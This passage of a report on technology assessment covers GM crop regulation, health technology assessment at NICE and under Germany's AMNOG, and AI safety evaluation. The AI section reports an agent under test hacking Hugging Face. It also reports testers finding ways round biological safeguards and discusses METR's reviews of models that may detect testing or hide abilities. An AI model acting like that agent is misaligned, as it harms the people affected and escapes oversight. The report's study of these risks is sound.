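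The effect on farming lasted much longer than the moratorium. The only modified crop that European farmers grow commercially is an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, before the moratorium. In recent years they have planted it on around 100,000 hectares or fewer, mostly in Spain, out of roughly 200 million hectares of modified crops worldwide. Since 2015 each EU country has been able to ban the growing of modified crops, and more than half have done so. European livestock still eat large quantities of imported modified soya, and shops may sell the meat without a label saying so.

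The moratorium therefore changed how farming developed in Europe but not in the rest of the world. It also shows how much the terms for resuming matter. At Asilomar, scientists agreed on conditions, and most of the work restarted soon afterwards. The five governments also set conditions, which the EU met by 2004, but planting never became widespread because their voters and retailers distrusted the crops for reasons that labelling could not address.

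### New rules for gene-edited plants

Newer techniques such as CRISPR, which scientists first described as an editing tool in 2012, can change a plant's genes without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the 2001 directive covered such plants, so they needed the same approval as older modified crops. The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2023. The EU adopted them on 17 June 2026 as Regulation 2026/1388, and they will apply from 17 July 2028.

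The regulation creates two categories:

- Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, the law treats them as conventional plants.
- Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes. They still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a label.

Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that Parliament insisted on an exception. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticidal substances cannot enter category 1, however small the change. Nearly all the modified crops grown today have one or both of these traits. A herbicide-tolerant maize could not take the quick route open to a drought-tolerant one, even if the edits were equally simple. Lawmakers have made some uses of the technology cheaper to develop than others, which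 is a clearer attempt to set direction than the moratorium was.

Opponents think the change goes too far, and EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) reports their complaint that Parliament failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. From the other side, Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, point out that the reform offers no equivalent route for farm animals or microorganisms. Sixteen years will pass between the description of CRISPR editing and the first application of rules written for it, so regulations, like machines, can become hard to change.

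### The limits of historical comparison

These comparisons cover too few countries to separate the many possible causes. Denmark differed from its rivals in its farm-machinery makers, its test station, its steady subsidies, its owners' association and its strong movement against nuclear power. It also had no aircraft industry, and Gipe and Möllerström think its turbines would probably have failed if it had, because engineers would have relied on aerospace methods. The Netherlands had an aircraft maker, Fokker, and its turbine industry failed, which fits their claim. But the Dutch test station also gave manufacturers no advice, which could explain the failure just as well.

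Historians also tend to choose cases because they know how the story ended. Suppose 40 governments each protect a young technology from competition, and four of the technologies come to dominate the world market. A historian who studied only those four would find early protection in every case and might recommend it, though the same policy had failed 36 times. To judge whether protection helps, the historian would also need to know how often unprotected technologies succeed. The Dutch wind industry is valuable evidence because it failed, and historians write fewer books about failures.

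The hardest problem in comparing these cases is that nobody can know what would have happened under different policies. No epidemic has ever come from gene splicing. Perhaps the guidelines prevented one, or perhaps the danger was always small. The rules were later relaxed without incident, which suggests that the danger was small for most experiments, but this is weak evidence about the most dangerous ones, which laboratories continued to restrict. European supermarkets were already rejecting ingredients from modified crops, so farmers might have planted few of these crops even if approvals had continued.

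The order of events can at least rule out some explanations. A board founded in 1986 cannot have caused a market share that Danish companies reached in 1985. Economists can also use a model to estimate what would have happened without a policy. Space War's *Policy not tech spurred Danish dominance in wind energy* describes such a model for two later Danish policies, a guaranteed price for wind power and, from 1999, certificates that rewarded owners for replacing old turbines. In the model, most small producers would have left the industry by 2011 without these policies. The certificates were also far more cost-effective than the guaranteed price at getting small producers to add or upgrade turbines. Such a model needs detailed records of many owners' decisions under rules that changed over time. In the 1970s, only a handful of people were choosing between designs, so there were too few decisions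 to estimate one.

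## Medical technology, where assessment is tied to payment

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the study of a medical technology's benefits and costs, usually to help a public health service or insurer decide whether to pay for it. Its influence is easier to measure than that of any other branch of technology assessment. Government agencies judge dozens of new drugs a year, which is enough to study statistically, and researchers can compare what doctors prescribed and what companies charged before and after each decision.

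### From Congress to national agencies

Health technology assessment (HTA) took much of its early form from the health programme that the US Office of Technology Assessment began in 1975. That year Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits asked the office whether someone should have to justify costly new medical technologies before they came into general use. *Office of Technology Assessment health program* (Banta and Behney, 2009), written by the programme's two leaders, describes the report on efficacy and safety that followed. The report found that good methods for testing treatments existed but that reliable results were hard to find. It recommended four steps: choose a technology, test it, combine the results of all studies, and send the conclusions to people who could act on them. The team became so absorbed in the evidence that it almost forgot to discuss how policymakers might use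 it, and added a short passage on this after the advisory panel's last meeting.

In 1979 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for elderly people, did not pay for preventive care. That year the office calculated that a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a bacterial infection, was cost-effective. Merck, which made the vaccine, took the report to every congressional office, and Congress told Medicare to pay for the vaccine. The office then analysed the more important flu vaccine, and Congress eventually added that too. Medicare also began to cover other services that the office found cost-effective, but not cholesterol screening, which the office found was not. The office's influence here was at the second level, a funding decision. Merck's lobbying must have helped, and this account comes from the people who ran the programme.

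The United States had a national health technology assessment (HTA) centre for only two years. Other countries set up permanent agencies, many of which followed the office's four steps.

### One appraisal in England

The British government created the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) in 1999, partly because patients' access to new drugs depended on where they lived. NICE's rules are in the 2013 regulations, *The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Constitution and Functions)*. Formally, an appraisal begins when the health secretary refers a technology to NICE. According to NICE's *Guide to the processes of technology appraisal* (2018), the company submits its evidence and an outside academic group reviews it. An independent committee also hears from doctors, patients and the officials who buy care for the National Health Service (NHS), and NICE consults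 interested parties before it publishes a recommendation.

The committee's main measure is the cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year at half that quality of life counts as 0.5. Trials usually end long before the patients die, so analysts use models to estimate a treatment's lifetime effect.

| Per patient | Existing treatment | New drug | Difference |
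|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Quality of each year | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| QALYs | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cost | £10,000 | £42,000 | £32,000 |

The new drug costs an extra £32,000 for one extra QALY. For more than 20 years, NICE compared such figures with a range of £20,000 to £30,000. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that a drug's cost per QALY normally had to be below £20,000, that committees considered factors such as uncertainty and innovation if it was within the range, and that a drug above £30,000 did not count as cost-effective. The committee would therefore probably have refused this drug. In April 2026 the range rose to £25,000 to £35,000, so the committee could now approve it. The company could strengthen its case by cutting the price by £7,000, to bring the cost per QALY down to £25,000.

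The committee could also approve the drug for only some patients. Suppose that one patient in three gains 2 QALYs and the others gain 0.5 each, which still averages 1. The drug then costs £16,000 per QALY for the first group and £64,000 for the rest. If a test can identify the first group, the committee will probably restrict the drug to them.

Once NICE recommends a treatment, the NHS must fund it, normally within three months. NICE can allow longer if, for example, staff need training. The regulations require health bodies to find the money in their existing budgets, so they have less to spend on other care.

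NICE accepts higher costs in special cases, such as £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for very rare diseases. *Benchmarking the UK's cost-effectiveness threshold* (2026), from the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), notes that the government announced the increase in NICE's standard range as part of a trade deal with the United States. Ministers have had the power to set the threshold since March 2026, but they still cannot dictate the result of an appraisal.

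### Approvals, prices and withdrawals

NICE recommends 91 percent of the treatments it evaluates, or about 70 a year, and expects the higher range to add three to five medicines annually. The 91 percent makes NICE look more permissive than it is, partly because many approvals cover only some of the patients for whom the drug is licensed. These restricted approvals made up 47 percent of positive decisions in *An Analysis of NICE’s Optimised Decisions from 2015 to 2024*, a study by the health economics institute OHE, and those from 2023 and 2024 covered on average 31 percent of the licensed patients. NICE's *Technology appraisal data* also lists 153 appraisals since 2000 that ended without a recommendation because the company sent no evidence.

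Approval often depends on a lower price. Corbacho, Drummond and colleagues (2020) examined 66 NICE appraisals of cancer drugs from 2008 to 2015 in *Does the use of health technology assessment have an impact*. NICE recommended 11 drugs, restricted 39 and refused 16. In 26 of the 50 positive decisions, the company had to offer a special arrangement, usually a confidential discount. Outsiders therefore seldom know how much NICE lowers prices.

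Prices are easier to follow in Germany, where a 2011 law known as AMNOG introduced a different system. A company can sell a new drug at any price it likes from the first day. Within six months, a committee of doctors, hospitals and insurers decides whether the drug is better than the existing treatment. The insurers' association and the company then negotiate a price, which should be in place after a year. If they cannot agree, an arbitration board sets it. The industry association vfa reports that two thirds of new drugs have had at least two price cuts (*Arzneimittelmarkt in 10 Zahlen*, 2025) and puts the savings since 2011 at more than €45 billion (*AMNOG sorgt 2025 für Einsparungen von zwölf Milliarden Euro*, 2025). The association has an interest in showing that its members have already given up a lot. Companies that expect a cut also have a reason to start with a high price, so part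 of the saving may not be real.

A company can instead take its drug off the German market. Staab, Walter and colleagues (2018), in *"Market withdrawals" of medicines in Germany after AMNOG*, found that companies had withdrawn 22 of the 139 drugs the committee assessed up to June 2016. The committee had found no added benefit in 21 of the 22, compared with 47 percent of all the drugs it assessed. Staab and colleagues, some of whom worked for the drug company Roche, stress that clinical guidelines recommended 15 of the 22 at the time of the assessment. In several cases, though, the guidelines recommended only the drug's class, so patients may have had a close substitute.

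### Uneven uptake by doctors

The best early study of prescribing is *What's the evidence that NICE guidance has been implemented?* (2004). Sheldon, Cullum and colleagues checked whether the trend in use changed when NICE published each of 12 pieces of guidance from its first two years. Use of some cancer drugs and of the obesity drug orlistat rose, but there was no visible change for hearing aids, hip replacements, implanted defibrillators or two kinds of keyhole surgery.

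In 2000 NICE advised dentists to stop removing healthy wisdom teeth. By the following year extractions were far below their 1995 level, but they had been falling just as fast before the guidance, so comparing only 1995 and 2001 would overstate its effect. Sheldon and colleagues concluded that doctors were more likely to follow guidance when their profession supported it, the evidence was convincing and it added no unfunded costs. Surgeons told them that NICE's advice on hip replacements overlooked the operation's complexity, though about two thirds to three quarters of the hip parts in the patient records the researchers audited met NICE's standard.

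Later work found a stronger response for cancer drugs. Corbacho and colleagues followed 11 of these drugs from 2011 to 2016 and found that use rose after a positive recommendation in England, Catalonia and Spain as a whole. The response was strongest in Catalonia, where hospitals had to wait for the regional verdict, and weakest in Spain as a whole, where a drug was available without one. Some of the rise is therefore a direct effect of the waiting rule, and is weak evidence that the assessment persuaded doctors.

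Even with guaranteed funding, many eligible patients do not get the drug. Gannon, Dodwell and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence into practice*, studied 168,449 women in England aged 50 or over diagnosed with invasive breast cancer between 2014 and 2019. NICE had recommended trastuzumab in 2006 for early cases with high levels of the protein HER2, which the drug targets. Among women with such early tumours, 78 percent of those in their fifties received it but only 9 percent of those aged 80 or over. Some older women were probably too frail for it or chose not to have it. Treatment rates across all stages of the disease also varied by region, from 58 to 70 percent. Frailty is a less likely reason for these differences, which remained after Gannon and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and other illnesses.

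Advice that carries no duty to fund the treatment can have a smaller effect. *Impact of NICE guidance on tamoxifen prescribing in England 2011–2017* found that after a NICE guideline suggested tamoxifen for preventing breast cancer, prescribing at the median medical practice peaked at only 11 percent above its earlier level. The drug is cheap, so cost was unlikely to be the main obstacle.

### Does it change trials or products?

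Payment decisions come after a company has developed its drug, but they could still influence design, the third level, if companies planned for them. The incentive is clear in Germany, where assessors ask how a drug compares with the existing treatment. *Joint Clinical Assessment in the EU HTA Regulation* examined 123 German assessments of drugs tested without a comparison group, and 64 percent ended with no proof of added benefit. A company that expects this result has good reason to add a comparison group. But it also has to satisfy the regulators who license drugs, and for a very rare disease it may not find enough patients. The German figures are evidence of pressure on companies, but they do not show how many changed their trials.

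Scientific advice applies the same pressure earlier. Since 2025, companies have been able to apply for a joint consultation with European assessors about what evidence an assessment will require, according to the consultancy MTRC. A company that asks while planning a trial can still change the comparison, the patients or the outcomes it measures. Chemists have usually settled on the molecule by then, so for drugs the advice affects the evidence much more than the product.

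Medical devices leave more room for changes, and early assessment uses the payment rule to guide them. For example, a company designing a sensor to prevent falls in hospital might expect the average patient to gain 0.02 QALYs and the hospital to save £100 on treating injuries. At £25,000 per QALY, the health gain is worth £500, so with the saving included, the hospital should pay no more than £600. If the prototype costs £900 to make, the engineers know before the first trial that they must simplify it or aim it at patients who fall more often. Dutch researchers have made such estimates, for example for electrical stimulation to relieve shoulder pain. Other researchers have adapted constructive technology assessment to medicine. Such work changes the design only if the developer acts on it, and a developer who has already spent years on a device may not want to.

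Payers can also pay while they wait for better evidence. Since 2016, NICE has been able to recommend a promising cancer drug for the Cancer Drugs Fund, a separate NHS budget. Patients receive the drug while the company collects more data, and NICE usually makes its final decision after about two years. In Germany the committee can put a time limit on its verdict. *Is an AMNOG Benefit Reassessment After Time Limitation Really a Risk to Drug Prices?* counted 142 such cases up to April 2024, or 15 percent of the total. Of the 68 the committee had reassessed, 49 percent led to a further price cut. This arrangement makes it profitable for a company to keep studying its product after launch, which partly addresses the first problem in the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to know early on. It does less about the second problem, that a technology is hard to control once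 it is established, because a health service may find it hard to withdraw a drug from patients already using it.

### Joint assessment in the European Union

Until recently, each European country assessed the same drug separately. Under a regulation that has applied since 12 January 2025, member states do some of this work together. *HTA Regulation* (Spony, 2026) lists joint clinical assessments, joint scientific consultations with companies, and a search for important technologies still in development.

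Each government first says which patients, comparison treatments and outcomes matter for its own decision. Assessors combine the answers into one set of questions, which the company's evidence has to address. The first assessment dealt with tovorafenib, a drug for a childhood brain tumour. Irish assessors led it with German colleagues, and the member states' coordination group approved the report on 30 April 2026, as NCPE's *Major milestone under the EU HTA Regulation* (2026) announced. According to Barbuto's *Update from the European Commission on the HTA Regulation* (2026), assessors had begun 18 assessments and completed one by late June. Reports on two lung cancer treatments followed in July. No later stage exists yet at EU level, so each country still decides for itself whether to pay and how much.

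Citeline's *HTA Regulation* explains that the joint reports must describe the evidence without reaching a verdict, and must not interfere with national decisions. This removes the link to payment that gave HTA its influence, though only for the first stage of the work. The reports will matter if national agencies use them instead of repeating the analysis, but only three have been published, too few to tell whether agencies will do so.

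### Why it works, and what it costs

England has one main buyer, and a company that wants to sell a drug widely there must satisfy it. Companies, doctors and officials may dislike the QALY, but they all know in advance how a committee will use it. The decision waits for the report, or in Germany for a year at most, so nobody has to persuade a minister to read it. Medicare's decision on the pneumococcal vaccine was similar, with one payer and a calculation it could use. The workshops and consensus conferences had few of these features, and their organisers had to hope that somebody with power would take an interest.

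Tying payment to assessment can delay access to new drugs. For years a NICE appraisal took about 12 months, and the NHS then had three more months to find the money. NICE now aims to publish its guidance within 90 days of a drug's licence. Germany pays for drugs from the day they launch, but companies can delay a launch there if they expect a low price. *Does health technology assessment compromise access to pharmaceuticals?* (Büssgen and Stargardt, 2023) measured the time between a drug's first sale anywhere in the world and its first sale in each country. After Germany's 2011 law, the average delay fell from 17.0 to 9.8 months in Germany and from 18.7 to 9.6 in Britain. The study estimated that Germany's delay fell by 2.0 months less than Britain's, and by 4.3 months less than that of five countries taken together. A critic replied that countries with longer delays had more room to improve,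 but this objection is weaker for Britain, where the delay was initially close to Germany's. Because Britain had NICE throughout, the comparison measures the effect of the German law and not of HTA in general. The study also found that the law slightly increased the number of drugs available in Germany.

Because the NHS budget is fixed, money spent on a newly approved drug is not available for other patients' care. Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Population-health impact of new drugs*, estimated that drugs NICE recommended from 2000 to 2020 gave patients 3.75 million QALYs and cost the NHS an extra £75.1 billion. The health ministry assumes that existing services produce one QALY for every £15,000. On that assumption, the same money would have produced 5 million QALYs elsewhere, so the approvals caused a net loss of 1.25 million. This conclusion depends heavily on the £15,000 figure.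 The drugs cost about £20,000 per QALY, so there would be no loss if existing services cost that much too. Even so, the study is awkward for NICE, whose threshold had no empirical basis when it was set and has now moved further from the ministry's figure.

HTA also works by answering a narrow question. A cost per QALY doesn't cover who controls patients' data or how a treatment affects a family. The American office had tried to include such matters in its first health report, which came before the one on efficacy. That report listed questions about how medical technology affects patients, families and society, using an implantable artificial heart as the example. Banta and Behney recall that it had little visible impact, perhaps because it tried to cover too much, and perhaps because few people were interested in the social questions. In 2009 they thought this was still largely the case.

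## What assessment and anticipation have done to AI so far

Few buyers of AI wait for an assessment the way the NHS waits for NICE. Assessors depend on politicians or companies choosing to act on their work, so they have influenced many documents but only a few policies and products. Most of the product changes followed tests that AI companies ran on their own models.

### Advice to governments

Ireland's National Economic and Social Council (NESC), which advises the prime minister, took up anticipatory governance by name in April 2026. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026), broadly surveys the technology, its ethics and its regulation, and ends with five "reflections". The report recommends that organisations start from a need rather than from the technology, and that they turn ethical principles into working tools. Government should build horizon scanning and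 scenario planning into its normal policy cycle and keep monitoring the results, which would complement the EU's AI Act and help to prevent lock-in. Everyone needs enough AI literacy to take part in decisions, and the public should debate where the red lines are.

None of the five specifies a law to amend, a sum to spend or a product to change, so it would be hard to show that the report caused any particular decision. So far, its influence has been at the first level, knowledge and debate.

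The technical chapter aged quickly. Citing research from 2025, NESC described the reasoning of language models as often shallow and likely to break down on complex tasks. In June, two months later, METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had completed software tasks that were beyond every public model METR had previously evaluated. NESC's advice about institutions doesn't depend on the technical description and has lasted better, but it is the vaguest part of the report.

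The established assessment offices have mostly worked on narrower questions. In April 2025 the US Government Accountability Office assessed generative AI's effects on the environment and on people. It found that developers generally did not publish how much energy and water their models used. The options it gave policymakers included better reporting and changing nothing. Britain's parliamentary office briefed members on AI in mental healthcare in January 2025, and the Swiss office published a study of deepfakes in 2024. A 2020 study for the European Parliament's technology panel examined whether AI was compatible with data protection law and concluded that companies needed clearer guidance.

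The Dutch and German offices worked closer to decisions. A Bundestag committee asked the German office for a paper on ChatGPT and received it in April 2023, in time for a public hearing. The Dutch interior ministry commissioned the Rathenau Institute to study generative AI, and the cabinet published its policy on it in January 2024, about a month after the study appeared. The study could have influenced that political decision, which would be influence at the second level, but the cabinet must already have been writing the policy when the study appeared.

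The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has the best claim to have affected a law. The EU, the Council of Europe and the United States all use its definition of an AI system in their rules or guidance, and NESC notes that the wording in the AI Act follows it closely. The definition comes from a 2019 OECD recommendation and its later revision, both of which predate the OECD's work on anticipatory governance. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes the OECD's framework for anticipatory governance, which has five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. Most of the paper sorts existing OECD projects under these headings, such as a monitor of AI incidents under strategic intelligence. It does not test whether any of the projects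 had changed a decision.

### Asking experts and the public

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Delphi study, in which researchers question experts anonymously in several rounds and share the group's answers between rounds so that each expert can reconsider. This version mapped disagreement instead of seeking consensus. The researchers invited 203 specialists in European AI policy, and 29 answered at least one of two questionnaires in mid-2024. Nearly all the answers came from academics, think tanks and EU officials, with only two from industry in the first round and one in the second.

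The experts wanted policies they did not expect to get. Eighty-six percent considered strong global institutions for governing AI by 2030 desirable, but only 28 percent thought them likely. Most expected AI to develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, which none of them wanted. Nearly half hoped for severe safety restrictions on larger models, though a similar share thought such restrictions unlikely. The experts also considered citizen participation very desirable, but ranked it last when they had to order their priorities.

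The experts also disagreed with part of the OECD's advice. Perset and colleagues recommend regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Only half of the experts thought sandboxes were important for keeping the AI Act up to date, the lowest share for any of the six measures. Money and staff for enforcement ranked highest, at 84 percent.

Each question received about 20 answers, so one person's answer shifts a result by about five percentage points, and only the large gaps mean much. Ojanen and colleagues also departed from the usual procedure by not giving the panel the full results of the first round, and seven of the 19 people in the second round had not taken part in the first. The study therefore cannot show whether experts change their minds when they see one another's reasons, which is the main attraction of the method.

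The study appeared in December 2025, about 18 months after the questionnaires. By then the AI Act was in force and the Commission had proposed loosening parts of the EU's digital rules. Experts had warned in the study that AI spreads faster than democratic decisions are made.

Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger asked 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators to write short stories imagining the consequences of generative AI in the news. The researchers then sorted the harms in the stories and the remedies that the writers proposed. This is an inexpensive way to find worries that developers might miss, but nobody who controlled a product had agreed to respond to the stories.

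Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI during its presidency of the EU in early 2024. Sixty randomly selected people met over three weekends and wrote recommendations for European policymakers, but EU negotiators had settled the main terms of the AI Act two months before the first meeting. The American panel on telecommunications in 1997 also met after policymakers had made the main decisions.

In 2023 the public had a small but direct influence on a commercial model. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written list of principles called a constitution. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the public's list and compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's list. The two lists overlapped by roughly half. The experimental model did as well on tests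 of language and mathematics and showed less bias on tests covering nine social categories.

Anthropic did not release that model. But when it launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it had added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. This is influence at the third level, the design of a product. It is one of the few cases in which members of the public changed an AI model that people could buy. However, the company ran the exercise, chose which principle to adopt, and could have adopted none.

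### Compulsory impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of the work's broader impact, including possible harm. The rule reached thousands of researchers, but they could write that their work had no foreseeable consequences for society, and reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement. The next year the conference replaced the requirement with a checklist.

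Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the papers accepted in 2020 and analysed their length, their themes and how willing authors were to discuss harms as well as benefits. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 and found a wide range of concerns, from privacy to the environment. So the rule made researchers write about effects that technical papers normally leave out.

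These studies could not show whether the rule changed any research. Authors wrote the statements when they submitted their papers, after they had chosen the problem, built the system and run the experiments. Fisher's laboratory conversations dealt with decisions that scientists still had to make, and even those conversations produced only small changes. A fair test would have been to ask a random half of grant applicants to write a statement before they designed their projects, and then compare the two groups' projects. NeurIPS does not control grants, but companies and public funders could run such a test.

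### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

The large AI companies have tied some of their own decisions to assessment. A company defines a dangerous capability, tests each new model for it, and promises particular safeguards if the model has it or if the tests cannot rule it out. Anthropic published its first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December.

One test, the uplift trial, compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. Suppose 6 of 40 volunteers can write a workable plan for growing a pathogen with only the internet, and 18 of 40 can with the model as well. The model has tripled the success rate, and the company must decide whether that crosses its threshold.

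| Model | What the company concluded | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out that it would help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons | Added filters that block such answers, and tighter security against theft of the model |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | OpenAI had no definite evidence of such help but decided to assume it | Added similar filters and closer monitoring of users |
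| Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out "critical" ability in cyberattacks | Slowed the model's development |

All three cases are examples of influence at the third level. The companies are the only source for what their tests found, but the filters exist, and they annoy legitimate biologists whose questions they block. Amodei wrote, in a reply to a critic reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), that the biological safeguards had been very costly commercially and that Anthropic adopted them after worrying results in uplift trials. A company would have some reason to block such questions anyway, since a weapon made with its product would ruin the company. The trials probably affected when the filters arrived and how strict they were.

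The Astra case went furthest because it affected development as well as release. OpenAI's framework rates a model "critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, and it requires safeguards while such a model is still in development. Chen (2026) reported the slowdown on 10 August in *OpenAI slows down Astra development due to cybersecurity concerns*. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for a wider slowdown: the evidence about Astra, and a July incident in which an AI agent under test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

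OpenAI did not anticipate the Hugging Face hack. According to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), it stopped testing models for two weeks, spent more on AI systems that monitor other agents, and kept some of its largest planned training runs on hold. It did not tell Reuters when the slowdown had begun, so outsiders cannot work out how long it lasted. They also cannot separate the effect of the threshold from that of the hack. The threshold was probably the deciding factor for Astra, since OpenAI was slowing that model before it announced the wider measures, but the hack had already happened by then. A model called GPT-6.2 Astra has since been released to the public.

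Companies can change the thresholds they set for themselves. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complained in October that the third version of Anthropic's policy had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. He also complained that a separate compliance framework put no binding limits on how Anthropic used models internally. Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons.

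Changing a threshold is not wrong in itself. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator adjusts the speed limit as the evidence changes. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, decide for themselves what counts as new evidence while competing with each other.

### Testing by outsiders before release

Governments and nonprofits also test models before or shortly after companies release them. The best documented effects of this testing are repairs to the models' security and safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI described how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of computers the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British government's AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways round its biological safeguards, and OpenAI changed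 the safeguards in response. Anthropic gave a similar account of its own work with the two institutes that month. These are third-level changes, and because the repairs followed the reports, there is little doubt that outsiders caused them.

Finding a flaw is easier than showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task, but it did so well that METR would have needed more and harder tasks to find its limit. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend from earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic.

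A threshold works poorly if the tests are too easy for the model, because a company can then learn that its model is capable but not that it is safe. Evaluators also depend on companies for early access to models. One expert in the European Delphi study said developers in Britain had promised this access but not provided it.

Public release may be too late to assess a model. A company can use a model in its own research for weeks or months before selling it, and the agent that attacked Hugging Face was still being tested. In a June progress report, METR (2026) called regular assessments of a whole company a much more promising way to judge misalignment risk than assessments of one model at its public release.

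### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has gone beyond occasional testing by letting METR review the company's own account of its risks. The 2026 reviews show how much this kind of scrutiny depends on what the reviewers and the public are allowed to see.

In February Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also criticised the argument for leaving out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating all of it.

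METR agreed about the risk because of other evidence, including its own tests, and expected Anthropic to correct the public report. In August, Anthropic's next report estimated how much AI was speeding up its research, the subject METR had said was missing. METR's criticism may have prompted the estimate, though by then Anthropic had its own reasons to measure the effect.

The August report's case on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Anthropic admits several weaknesses in the argument, such as that its models may notice more often than it believes that they are being tested. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

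Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, there will be less reason to think the risk is low as the models improve.

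These reviewers saw only the internal version of the report and could not inspect the data behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it did neither and the reviewers changed no conclusions. Anthropic had removed some examples from the public report, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

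The terms changed while that review was in progress. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR now had access like an employee's, the first step in Amodei's September proposal. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluators. Anthropic says it uses outsiders because it wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything, since some of the information would help criminals or competitors. It requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company.

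Six METR employees have desks, computers and internal tools at Anthropic. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto their conclusions. It can still require them to leave out some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, pointed out that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

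The results came three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even with access to all the evidence, METR's staff and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain how to interpret it.

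One of METR's findings required access to Anthropic's private documents. Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR found that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator.

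At a factor of 2, a year's research takes 182.5 days, and at 1.97 it takes about 185. The public statement was accurate but suggested a comfortable margin, and METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

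All this is influence at the first level. In its reviews, METR has corrected Anthropic's reasoning and told the public things that Anthropic had not. There is no public record of a METR review delaying a model, changing its training or stopping its internal use. Anthropic did announce its 14-day wait and its training delay within about a month of letting the evaluators in. But Amodei had been arguing for such measures since September, so the evaluators probably did not cause them but may now be able to check whether the company keeps its word.

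Anthropic's arrangement is more specific than the promise of outside evaluators in the White House accord, which OpenAI also signed. Amodei hopes that rivals will copy it, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its practices to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If OpenAI or Google gave outsiders the same access and freedom to publish, that would be good evidence for his view.

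### The European code and the Commission's powers

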